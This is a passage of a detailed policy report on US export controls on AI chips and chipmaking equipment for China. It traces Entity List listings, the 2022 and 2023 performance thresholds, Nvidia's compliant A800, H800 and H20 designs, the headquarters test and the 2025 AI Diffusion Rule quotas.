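Whether the sale of Honor was evasion depends on whether Huawei really gave up control, and the terms suggest that it did, at least formally. If Huawei kept no shares, the 50 percent ownership threshold that BIS adopted in 2025 would not have extended Huawei's restrictions to Honor. The sale is also good evidence that the controls hurt Huawei, which gave up a large phone brand because it could no longer get the parts.

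### Other listings, and a second list

BIS used the Entity List differently against three other Chinese technology companies. In June 2019 it listed the supercomputer maker Sugon and related chip companies that made processors based on technology from the American firm AMD. The listing stopped a transfer of know-how as well as sales of goods.

BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List in December 2020. It set a presumption of denial for items needed only to make the most advanced chips, those of 10 nanometres and below, and said it would review licence applications for all other items case by case. SMIC might therefore still be able to buy equipment for its older production lines, although much chipmaking equipment can be used for both older and advanced chips.

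In April 2021 BIS listed seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including Phytium, which designs processors. In 2015 it had listed the institutions that built and ran the Tianhe machines. Now it was also targeting companies that designed Chinese replacements for American chips. But BIS did not give Phytium a footnote 1 designation, so the Huawei rule did not cover processors that a Taiwanese factory made to Phytium's designs.

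In December 2020, BIS introduced the Military End-User List. Sellers already needed a licence to send certain items to China, Russia or Venezuela if they knew that the buyer was a "military end user". According to the rule in the Federal Register, this term can include a company whose work supports military uses, which is hard for a seller to judge. The list named some of these companies, starting with 58 in China and 45 in Russia. It is not complete, so sellers must still judge whether an unlisted company is a military end user. The licence requirement is narrower than Huawei's because it covers only specified items.

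### The case for and against listing

The clearest advantage of listing companies by name is speed. BIS restricted Huawei and 68 affiliates in one afternoon, without having to say which technologies were dangerous. A control based on technical thresholds takes longer to write, and companies can design products that stay just below the thresholds. Listing is also precise, so TSMC could stop supplying Huawei and keep making chips for its other Chinese customers.

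Requiring a licence for everything has side effects. Companies warned BIS that Huawei phones without software updates would be a security risk to their users, many of them American. BIS also had to exempt some low-level technology shared in standards organisations, where American engineers work alongside Huawei's.

The main weakness of listing companies by name is delay. Huawei had been on the Entity List for a year before BIS restricted its supply of chips from TSMC, and for fifteen months before BIS listed its cloud businesses. BIS listed the server maker Inspur in 2023 but did not list several of its subsidiaries until 2025.

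Huawei also had time to build up stocks. To protect foreign factories from sudden losses, the May 2020 rule exempted chips already in production if they shipped before 14 September. BIS refused to extend this period to six months, but TSMC still delivered 8.8 million of the 15 million advanced 5-nanometre chips Huawei had ordered, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. Some of Huawei's stock seems to have lasted for years. The chip analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC processor packaged around the third quarter of 2020 in a Huawei laptop launched in December 2023, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #HiSilicon*. That date fits stockpiling better than a new breach of the rule, though one laptop is not enough to estimate how many chips Huawei had saved.

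TSMC's chips were outside US jurisdiction, so naming more companies would not have stopped its deliveries to Huawei. Footnote 1 stopped them by extending US jurisdiction to chips made with American equipment, which nearly every advanced chip factory used and Huawei could not quickly replace. BIS applied the rule only to companies it had named, so other Chinese buyers could still order from the same factories.

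Under these rules, BIS learned from licence applications what suppliers wanted to sell to the companies it had named, including chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. It could not routinely see sales abroad to affiliates it had not named, orders from companies that hid their links to Huawei, or computing power that listed companies rented from others.

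## October 2022: controls on the chips and tools that advanced AI depends on

Until October 2022, a Chinese company that was not on BIS's Entity List could usually buy the best American AI chips without a licence. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which BIS issued on 7 October, restricted chips above a certain performance for every buyer in China, along with the equipment China would need to make such chips itself. BIS kept the Entity List and strengthened it, but sellers of AI chips now had to look first at the chip's specifications and the delivery address.

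### Why BIS restricted a whole country

In the rule, BIS said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. BIS had given similar reasons for the Tianhe listings in 2015, but by 2022 it had lost confidence that it could separate military buyers from civilian ones. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China tries to remove the barriers between its civilian and military industries, and BIS said this made it harder to tell which goods would end up in restricted uses.

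*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the 2015 Intel restrictions ended direct sales to NUDT, the military university behind the Tianhe machines, but that shell companies helped it keep getting the newest Intel chips. Tianhe-2A is a poor example of this, since its Intel processors were older ones already in Guangzhou. Shell companies can still get around an Entity List entry, though, because it only stops sellers who recognise the buyer.

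Sullivan (2022) had given a broader reason three weeks before the rule, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Kendler (2022) repeated this aim in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, when she explained the rule to companies for BIS.

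The two reasons lead to different rules. If only military use mattered, BIS would want to approve sales to harmless buyers whenever it could identify them. If the aim is the largest possible lead, even a harmless buyer's purchases are a problem because they help China's AI industry as a whole. The rule mostly follows Sullivan's reasoning, since a Chinese hospital that wanted restricted chips faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

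Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, described the rule more narrowly. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said that BIS was acting purely for national security and did not want to decouple the US and Chinese economies. When an audience member asked whether the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military, Estevez replied that security would override that concern, and that China could still make ordinary chips for cars and washing machines.

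### The two thresholds of 2022

BIS created two new categories on the Commerce Control List, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A chip fell into 3A090 only if it reached both of these thresholds:

1. **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. BIS later called it total processing performance (TPP).
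2. **Interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second.** This is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with other chips, adding up both directions over all its connections but leaving out the links to its working memory.

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

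BIS included interconnect speed because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and those chips constantly exchange results. According to CSIS, BIS intended this second threshold to cover chips designed for data centres and spare powerful chips for individual machines, such as games consoles.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, reached both thresholds. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a replacement called the A800.

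| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance (trillions of 16-bit operations per second × 16) | 4,800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 |
| Interconnect speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| In category 3A090? | Must reach both | Yes | No |

The A800's other main specifications were the same or almost the same as the A100's, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia had to make the lower speed permanent. Nvidia told Reuters that it had done so (Euronews, 2022).

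An analyst quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* called the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. The loss depends on how much of a job's time goes to transferring data between chips. If a job on A100s spends a fifth of its time on these transfers, which take one and a half times as long on A800s, the whole job would take about 10 percent longer. A customer could make up for that by buying more chips.

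Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia also kept the H800, the Chinese version of its next-generation H100, below 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score more than three times the processing threshold. But the controls covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could still legally sell the H800 to China without a licence. BIS dropped the interconnect test when it revised the thresholds in October 2023.

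### Supercomputers, chip factories and American staff

The rule also controlled less advanced goods if the supplier knew that they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule could in principle cover A800s, since about 5,000 of them in that space would reach the 64-bit threshold, going by Nvidia's published figures. But a supplier selling to a server maker might never learn how many of the chips ended up in one room.

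Another end-use control covered chip factories in China that make any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND, or storage memory, with 128 layers or more

Suppliers needed a licence to send such a factory any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary. End-use controls normally depend on what the supplier knows. However, suppliers of chipmaking equipment or materials also needed a licence if they knew the goods were going to a Chinese chip factory but did not know how advanced its chips were, which gave them a reason to find out.

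BIS also required any "US person" to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the goods they supplied or serviced were not subject to the EAR. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. For example, an American engineer in Shanghai could no longer repair a Dutch machine in such a factory without a licence.

ECRA lets BIS control such activities only in connection with a short list of uses, including nuclear weapons and missiles. BIS reasoned that the most advanced chips could contribute to those programmes, and that American staff often could not tell whether they would. It therefore required a licence for supporting advanced factories in general. This is a broad reading of the law, and BIS did not apply it to Americans who rented computing power to Chinese customers. Estevez said he wanted to reach people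 who made decisions or worked on the production lines, not "the billing clerk". He did not know how many people would have to leave their jobs.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and they can go from there to China without passing through the United States. BIS therefore needed a foreign direct product rule to cover them reliably. The Huawei version of that rule depended on the customer, while the new version for advanced computing depended on the product and its destination. A foreign-made chip was subject to the EAR if it met the 3A090 thresholds, it relied on specified US technology or equipment, and the supplier knew it was going to China. A second new rule did the same for parts going into Chinese supercomputers.

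The advanced computing rule also stopped Chinese companies from having such chips made abroad. If a company headquartered in China used American software to design a chip above the thresholds, it needed a licence to send the production technology to a factory in any other country. Estevez said that TSMC could no longer make such a chip and sell it back to China. This clause made the licence requirement depend partly on where a company was headquartered, a year before BIS applied a headquarters test to chip buyers.

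BIS also considered where a factory's owner was headquartered when it reviewed license applications for chipmaking equipment. It applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and reviewed applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

BIS went further with 28 organisations already on the Entity List, adding a "footnote 4" that extended US jurisdiction to a wide range of foreign-made items for them, whatever the items' performance. The group included NUDT, the Tianhe centres, Sugon and several AI companies, such as SenseTime and iFlytek. It also included Phytium, a processor designer that BIS had still allowed to order from Taiwanese factories when it listed the company in 2021. BIS said ordinary export controls would not work on these organisations because American companies now made many supercomputer parts outside the United States.

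### Why chipmaking tools are a chokepoint

Critics of the first restrictions on Nvidia had argued that they would help China in the long run, because Chinese AI companies would have to buy Chinese chips, giving Chinese designers the customers and revenue they lacked. CSIS accepts this reasoning but says the October rule was designed to prevent this outcome by restricting chip design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines.

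The machines are probably the hardest part of this chain to replace. Only a few companies make each type, and CSIS says that no advanced chip factory can operate without American machines. Factories also rely on the suppliers after the sale for spare parts and maintenance engineers. Even a smuggled etching machine soon needs maintenance, unlike a smuggled AI chip, which can run for years with little help from Nvidia.

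BIS placed some advanced tools, many of which deposit thin layers of metal on a chip, in a new category, 3B090. Estevez said there were about eleven of these tools and that only American companies made them. But China also bought machines from the Dutch company ASML, which dominates lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light), and from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron. The advanced computing rule covered foreign-made chips and computers, not these machines, so a Dutch machine with few American parts could remain outside US jurisdiction.

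The United States had consulted its allies but acted before they agreed to match its controls. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (Allen and Benson, 2023) calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". If companies elsewhere had sold China the tools instead, American toolmakers would have lost sales without China losing access to the machines. Estevez called the rule a "down payment" that showed allies the United States was willing to bear costs itself.

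The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list from July. In September, the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rule or copied the American restrictions on staff. Chinese factories had about nine months after the American rule to buy the Japanese machines, and almost eleven to buy the Dutch ones.

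### How well the logic held up

Estevez expected evasion from the start, saying "of course they're going to try to circumvent this." The A800 let Nvidia lawfully avoid the chip thresholds. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reported that production began in the third quarter of 2022. Nvidia had advance notice because it and AMD had received "is informed" letters about their best chips some weeks before the rule. By early November, the Chinese server makers Inspur and H3C were offering machines with A800s.

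A rule without published thresholds would be harder to design around, but companies would not know what they could sell. Estevez also said BIS expected to keep the threshold where it was as chips improved. A fixed threshold catches more products each year and widens the gap between what China can buy and what everyone else can. While the H800 was legal, though, China could buy a chip much faster than the A100 at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI mostly uses.

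CSIS reported that Chinese buyers, expecting tighter controls, had also been stockpiling chipmaking equipment far beyond normal demand. BIS tried to limit this by acting quickly. The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. Server makers that had received no letter therefore had two more weeks to ship computers containing A100s. BIS defended this timing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and store parts for future supercomputers.

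The same thing happened with chips a year later. After BIS announced the October 2023 revision, which covered the A800 and H800, Nvidia tried to deliver some of its 2024 Chinese orders before the mid-November deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2023). The US government then told Nvidia that the restrictions on its chips applied immediately. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy A800s for about a year, and the new rule could not reverse those sales.

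The equipment controls have probably held up better, though not perfectly. Estevez acknowledged in 2022 that factories can push older tools beyond their intended level, though not on a large scale. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the 14-nanometre threshold. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026), Estevez, by then at the law firm, said that Chinese chipmakers were still a couple of generations behind and that the tool controls limited their ability to produce at scale. He was defending his own policy, but his account is consistent with the Huawei phone, since a factory can make some advanced chips with older tools and still be unable to make enough of them cheaply.

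### Chips that never went to China

The rule required a licence for chips going "to or within" China. The table shows how this applied to A100s in late 2022, assuming that no party is on the Entity List and the seller knows of no plan to send the chips on to China.

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys chips for its data centre in Shanghai | Yes |
| An American company buys chips for its data centre in Shanghai | Yes |
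| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys chips for a data centre in Singapore | No |
| The subsidiary later sends those chips to Shanghai | Yes, for the reexport |
| A Singaporean company buys chips for Singapore and rents them to a company in Shanghai | No |

An American company in Shanghai thus faced a stricter rule than a Chinese company in Singapore. The Singapore subsidiary could buy the chips openly under its own name. If it later moved them to China it would break the law, but BIS would have no licence application to alert it. BIS closed one such route in January 2023 by extending the controls to Macau, because goods sent there might go on to mainland China. In October 2023 it addressed foreign subsidiaries more generally with the headquarters test.

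Renting was harder to control, because the chips stayed in Singapore and BIS had held since 2009 that computing power is a service, not an export. The supercomputer control applied only to machines located in China or going there. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on A100s it could not import. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the controls of 2022 and 2023 relied on an ability to verify how buyers used the chips, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power, but provided no means of doing any of this.

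BIS did gain a new way to check on buyers inside China. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes a second rule of 7 October, aimed at governments that block end-use checks. In these checks, American officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are still there and inspect its records. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts trade with companies BIS cannot verify. After another 60 days, BIS could begin moving the company to the Entity List. BIS had only one export control officer in Beijing, although Estevez said intelligence agencies and other officials supported that officer's work.

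BIS expected the chip controls to add 1,600 licence applications a year. That estimate may have been too high, since Estevez said three weeks later that companies do not bother to apply when they know BIS will refuse.

Under the October 2022 rules, BIS received license applications that listed which advanced chips and chipmaking tools suppliers wanted to send to China and who would receive them. BIS could not learn from these applications how many A800s and H800s Chinese companies bought, which chips those companies' subsidiaries installed abroad, or how much computing power they rented outside China.

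## October 2023 to December 2024: the buyer's parent company becomes the test

In October 2023 a BIS rule closed the gap that had let Chinese companies buy advanced AI chips through subsidiaries abroad. From 17 November, sellers needed a licence to send such chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The rule also set new chip thresholds and extended the licence requirement to about forty more countries.

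### The headquarters test

BIS acted after public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It worried that these companies would keep using overseas facilities to train AI models that they could no longer train on new chips in China.

The headquarters test requires a licence if the seller knows that controlled chips, or computers containing them, are destined for a company whose own headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies even if the goods are going to a close American ally, such as Japan. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so that chips going straight from a Taiwanese factory to such a company became subject to the EAR. This applies whether the company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end-user.

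Suppose three companies in Malaysia each order servers containing Nvidia's H100 chip. None of them is on the Entity List, and the servers will stay in Malaysia.

| Buyer | Licence needed from November 2023? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian firm that will use the servers itself | No | Neither the firm nor any parent is based in a D:5 country |
| The Malaysian subsidiary of a group based in Beijing | Yes | The ultimate parent is based in China |
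| A Malaysian firm that will rent the servers to the same Beijing group | No | The firm receives and runs the servers, and the Beijing group gets only a service |

The group in Beijing could end up using the same chips in the second and third cases. BIS knew about rental and asked cloud providers how they might identify customers who were developing powerful AI models. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identity. But the October 2023 rule covered Chinese companies that operated data centres abroad, not those that rented from someone else.

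The test also loosened one control. Since 2022, Americans had needed a licence to service foreign machines in any advanced chip factory in China. BIS now limited this requirement to factories whose owner or ultimate parent was based in Macau or a D:5 country. An American engineer could therefore service foreign machines in a Korean-owned factory in China without this licence.

### Parents and listed owners

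The headquarters test applies to subsidiaries that BIS has never listed. If a Chinese group set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and ordered chips through it the next day, the seller would already need a licence. The Entity List's restrictions would have applied only after BIS found the subsidiary and published its name.

An ownership rule, like the one the Treasury used and BIS adopted in 2025, also covers new subsidiaries automatically, but only if a listed party owns enough of them. The table compares the two tests for Malaysian companies that are not themselves listed.

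| Buyer of AI chips | Headquarters test | 50 percent ownership by a listed party |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an unlisted group based in Beijing | Licence | No licence |
| Subsidiary of a listed group based in Beijing | Licence | Licence |
| Subsidiary of a listed company based in Turkey | No licence | Licence |
| Joint venture owned half by a listed Beijing group and half by a Malaysian family firm | Unclear | Licence |

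The joint venture's status is unclear because BIS had not said how to identify an ultimate parent when two owners have equal shares. In the rule, BIS asked the public how to define a company "headquartered" in a D:5 country and whether sellers could get the information they needed to apply the test.

A company's place of registration is a poor guide to where it is headquartered. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. A seller checking a Malaysian customer might find a shareholder in Singapore that is owned by a Cayman Islands company with its head office in China. The law also depends on what the seller knows, so a seller might not question a customer with a convincing local owner. A company could even try to escape the test by moving its head office to Singapore.

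The test also treats a Chinese supermarket chain's Malaysian branch office the same as a military supplier's, because BIS had decided in 2022 that it could not reliably tell the two kinds of company apart. But the test restricts fewer items than most Entity List entries do, so the Malaysian subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese group could still buy ordinary processors.

BIS also gave contract chipmakers a way to spot restricted designs. An order from a company based in a D:5 country became a red flag if the factory knew that the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory used in AI chips. The factory could estimate the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the usual transistor density of its production process. It did not have to count parts of the product that another factory would make. The red flag did not apply if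 the factory receiving the order had no reason to know about the memory.

### New thresholds for chips

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, which Nvidia had used to design the A800 and H800. BIS replaced it with *performance density*, which measures how much computing power a chip has for its size. The two formulas are:

- **TPP** = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation
- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

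MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second. Manufacturers normally count each of these as two operations, so the formula multiplies by two, and TPP normally gives a chip the same score as the 2022 measure. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The applicable die area covers the processor dies (pieces of silicon) made with non-planar transistors.

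BIS used these measures to divide chips into two groups.

| Category | A chip falls into it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful | TPP is at least 4,800; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, less powerful | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or TPP is at least 1,600, and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

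Without the density test, a company could have divided a powerful processor into several smaller ones and sold them together. For example, eight chips, each with an eighth of an H100's computing power and area, would have individual TPPs below 2,000 but the same density as the H100, so they would fall into 3A090.a.

BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for data-centre chips in 3A090.b and the most powerful gaming chips. A seller that wanted to send one of these chips to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to object. One notice could cover several shipments under the same purchase order. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, but only 200 more licence applications. It also reported receiving fewer applications than forecast in the first year of the 2022 controls.

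### Why the H20 stayed legal

Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. This table applies the formulas to Nvidia's performance figures for the fastest version of the H100 and for the H20. It leaves out the higher speeds that chips can reach by skipping zeros in the data, which BIS does not count.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | 1,979 | 296 |
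| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Die area in square millimetres | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |
| Category | 3A090.a | Neither |

The H20 has a TPP just below 2,400, so it does not meet the first test for 3A090.b. Its TPP is above 1,600, but its density is below the 3.2 needed for the second test. At the end of 2024, Nvidia could therefore still sell it to unlisted commercial customers in China without a licence or a notice to BIS.

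The H20's density is low because it is a fairly slow chip built on a large piece of silicon. With the same computing power on a die of 740 square millimetres or smaller, it would have needed a notice or a licence. The density test therefore made legal chips more expensive to produce, since Nvidia had to use almost as much silicon for an H20 as for a chip with more than six times its computing power.

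The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training AI models, where computing power matters most. By TPP, it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100. But BIS's thresholds did not cover memory. The H20 had 96 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80, and could read it about a fifth faster. This helps when a trained model is answering users, because the chip must keep reading the model's parameters from memory. Because the rules did not limit interconnect speed, Nvidia could also let H20s exchange data at the H100's full speed.

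The A800 had the same computing power as the A100 but a somewhat slower interconnect, while the H20 kept the H100's interconnect speed with most of the computing power removed. The new thresholds therefore restricted training more tightly, but a chip that was good at running models could still be legally exported.

BIS also asked industry to propose a different solution, in which the hardware would stop customers from combining too many chips. In its example, up to 256 chips could exchange data freely with each other, but only very slowly with anything outside the group. Each chip would check a cryptographic signature from the others. If such a limit were hard to remove, BIS could exempt the chips from the controls, since customers could use them to train small and medium-sized models but not the largest ones. In the meantime, BIS had to rely on its thresholds.

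### About forty more countries

Until November 2023, the licence requirement for AI chips applied only to deliveries to China or Macau. BIS then extended it to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for close partners that also appear in Groups A:5 or A:6. The D groups cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns or are under an arms embargo. The newly covered countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

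BIS acted to prevent diversion and was most concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS applied a presumption of denial to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). For other countries, it presumed approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was based in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS would therefore probably license H100s for an Emirati company in Dubai but refuse them to a Chinese group's Dubai subsidiary. Because the Emirati company had to apply, BIS would learn its name before the chips left, could ask whether it planned to rent them to a Chinese group, and could attach conditions about its customers. BIS had no such chance with the local firm in Malaysia, because Malaysia was not among the added countries.

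The wider requirement could also have disrupted the supply chain, since some chips pass through these countries for assembly or testing. BIS issued a temporary general licence, valid until the end of 2025, that let companies there continue this work on chips meant for use elsewhere. Eligibility again depended on where the company doing the work was headquartered, so a Taiwanese-owned plant in China could qualify but a Chinese-owned one could not.

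### Data centres approved in advance

Some buyers in the added countries wanted many shipments over several years, and each shipment could have needed its own licence. Crosby and López-Casero's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) reports that BIS offered these buyers an alternative on 30 September 2024. BIS opened its Validated End User programme to data centres. The programme had already approved certain recipients in China and India. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that once BIS approves a data centre, suppliers can ship eligible goods to it without applying for individual licences.

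The programme is open to data centres in any country where AI chips need a licence, except D:5 countries. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant must give BIS:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevent this
- details of its dealings with organisations on US restricted lists
- its plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access
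- an explanation of how much computing power different uses will need

The host country's government must also give assurances that the technology will be safe. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then review the application together. They can set conditions, such as a cap on the computing power supplied to particular companies or countries.

An approved data centre must let American officials inspect it. It must report twice a year which chips it has, when they arrived, who its customers are and how they use the computing power. It cannot pass chips to another company in the same country, and it needs separate permission to send them abroad.

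The programme gave BIS a regular way to see who was using chips remotely, which the headquarters test did not. But it was voluntary, and BIS expected only ten applications. A data centre that did not want to share its customer list could ask its suppliers to apply for ordinary licences instead. In Malaysia, where most buyers did not yet need a licence, a local operator had no reason to join.

### The December 2024 package

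On 2 December 2024, BIS issued its next large set of rules, which returned to the supply of parts and machines for Chinese chip factories. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) argues that China was responding to the earlier controls by building more factories and paying domestic companies to develop chipmaking equipment.

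One new control covered high-bandwidth memory, memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. BIS put it in a new category, 3A090.c, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes. The memory was another chokepoint because two Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of it. A Chinese designer might get a processor made in China but still need foreign memory for a competitive AI chip.

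The control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor whose main function was computing. A Chinese company now needed a licence to buy the memory separately, but it could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes attached. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply, which gave customers four weeks to stock up.

Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool among the other new controls. To cover machines made abroad, BIS added two foreign direct product rules. One applies to the most sensitive equipment going to any buyer in Macau or a D:5 country. The other applies to a wider range of equipment if a company with a new "footnote 5" on its Entity List entry takes part in the deal.

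A single chip can bring a whole machine under either rule, and so under US jurisdiction. For example, a Singaporean company's machine may have few American parts but still be covered because its control chip comes from a factory that uses American equipment. In BIS's view, American tools are so common in chip factories that sellers should treat any machine containing a chip as a red flag.

BIS made exceptions for a group of countries that could control the equipment themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands. As a result, the seller's headquarters could matter as well as the buyer's. If a Singaporean and a Dutch toolmaker both shipped from factories in Malaysia to a footnote 5 company, the Singaporean company would need a licence for a much wider range of equipment.

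### Listing the companies around Huawei

A companion rule, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, named the companies BIS wanted to restrict. It added 140 entries and changed 14 existing ones, according to Alston & Bird (2024). Morgan Lewis reports that nine of the new entries and seven of the changed ones received special restrictions on foreign-made items.

The additions included several companies with reported links to Huawei, such as the chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Huawei did not openly own these companies, and some had money from the Shenzhen city government, so an ownership rule might have missed them. The headquarters test already restricted their purchases of AI chips, but it did not cover most of the equipment they needed to make their own. BIS had to identify them one at a time, much as it had with Huawei's affiliates from 2019.

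The list also helped sellers, who already needed a licence to supply advanced chip factories in China but could not always tell which factories were advanced. Companies had asked BIS to publish names. BIS agreed that this would make the controls work better, but warned that companies still had to check buyers not on the list.

Between October 2023 and December 2024, BIS began receiving licence applications for AI chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world and to any buyer in about forty more countries. It also began receiving notices about some less powerful chips going to China, and gained the right to customer reports from approved data centres. It could not routinely see how many H20s Chinese companies bought, or which Chinese groups rented chips from local firms in countries such as Malaysia.

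## January to May 2025: the worldwide licence rule and its withdrawal

At the start of 2025, a Malaysian-owned company could still order H100s without a US licence. On 13 January, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for the most powerful AI chips worldwide. Sellers had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

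### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, gave two main reasons for requiring licences worldwide. BIS wanted to know where the chips were and who was using them, because Chinese companies had reportedly bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. It also wanted a say in where companies built the large clusters of chips that train the most capable AI models. The rule dealt with large numbers of chips in the rest of the world, whereas BIS's earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers out of China.

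The new requirement covered chips in 3A090.a and computers containing them. Its effect depended on the buyer's country.

| Group | Members | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partner countries | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Companies based there could use a licence exception |
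| Embargoed countries | China and the rest of Country Group D:5, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |
| Quota countries | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval until the country had used up its quota, then refusal |

To use the exception, a buyer in a partner country also had to be headquartered in one. A German company in Frankfurt could use it, but the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Malaysian group could not. The buyer also had to promise not to pass the chips to companies based outside the partner countries, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send this promise to BIS only for buyers receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS would therefore have learned much less about buyers in Germany than about buyers in Malaysia.

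### The quota

Between 2025 and 2027, sellers could ship chips with a combined TPP of 790 million to each quota country under ordinary licences. The fastest version of the H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) likewise puts the quota at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. But the quota was set in computing power, so newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the quota would have covered about 22,000 of them.

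This was the total for all three years, and it was the same for India as for Luxembourg. A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the total.

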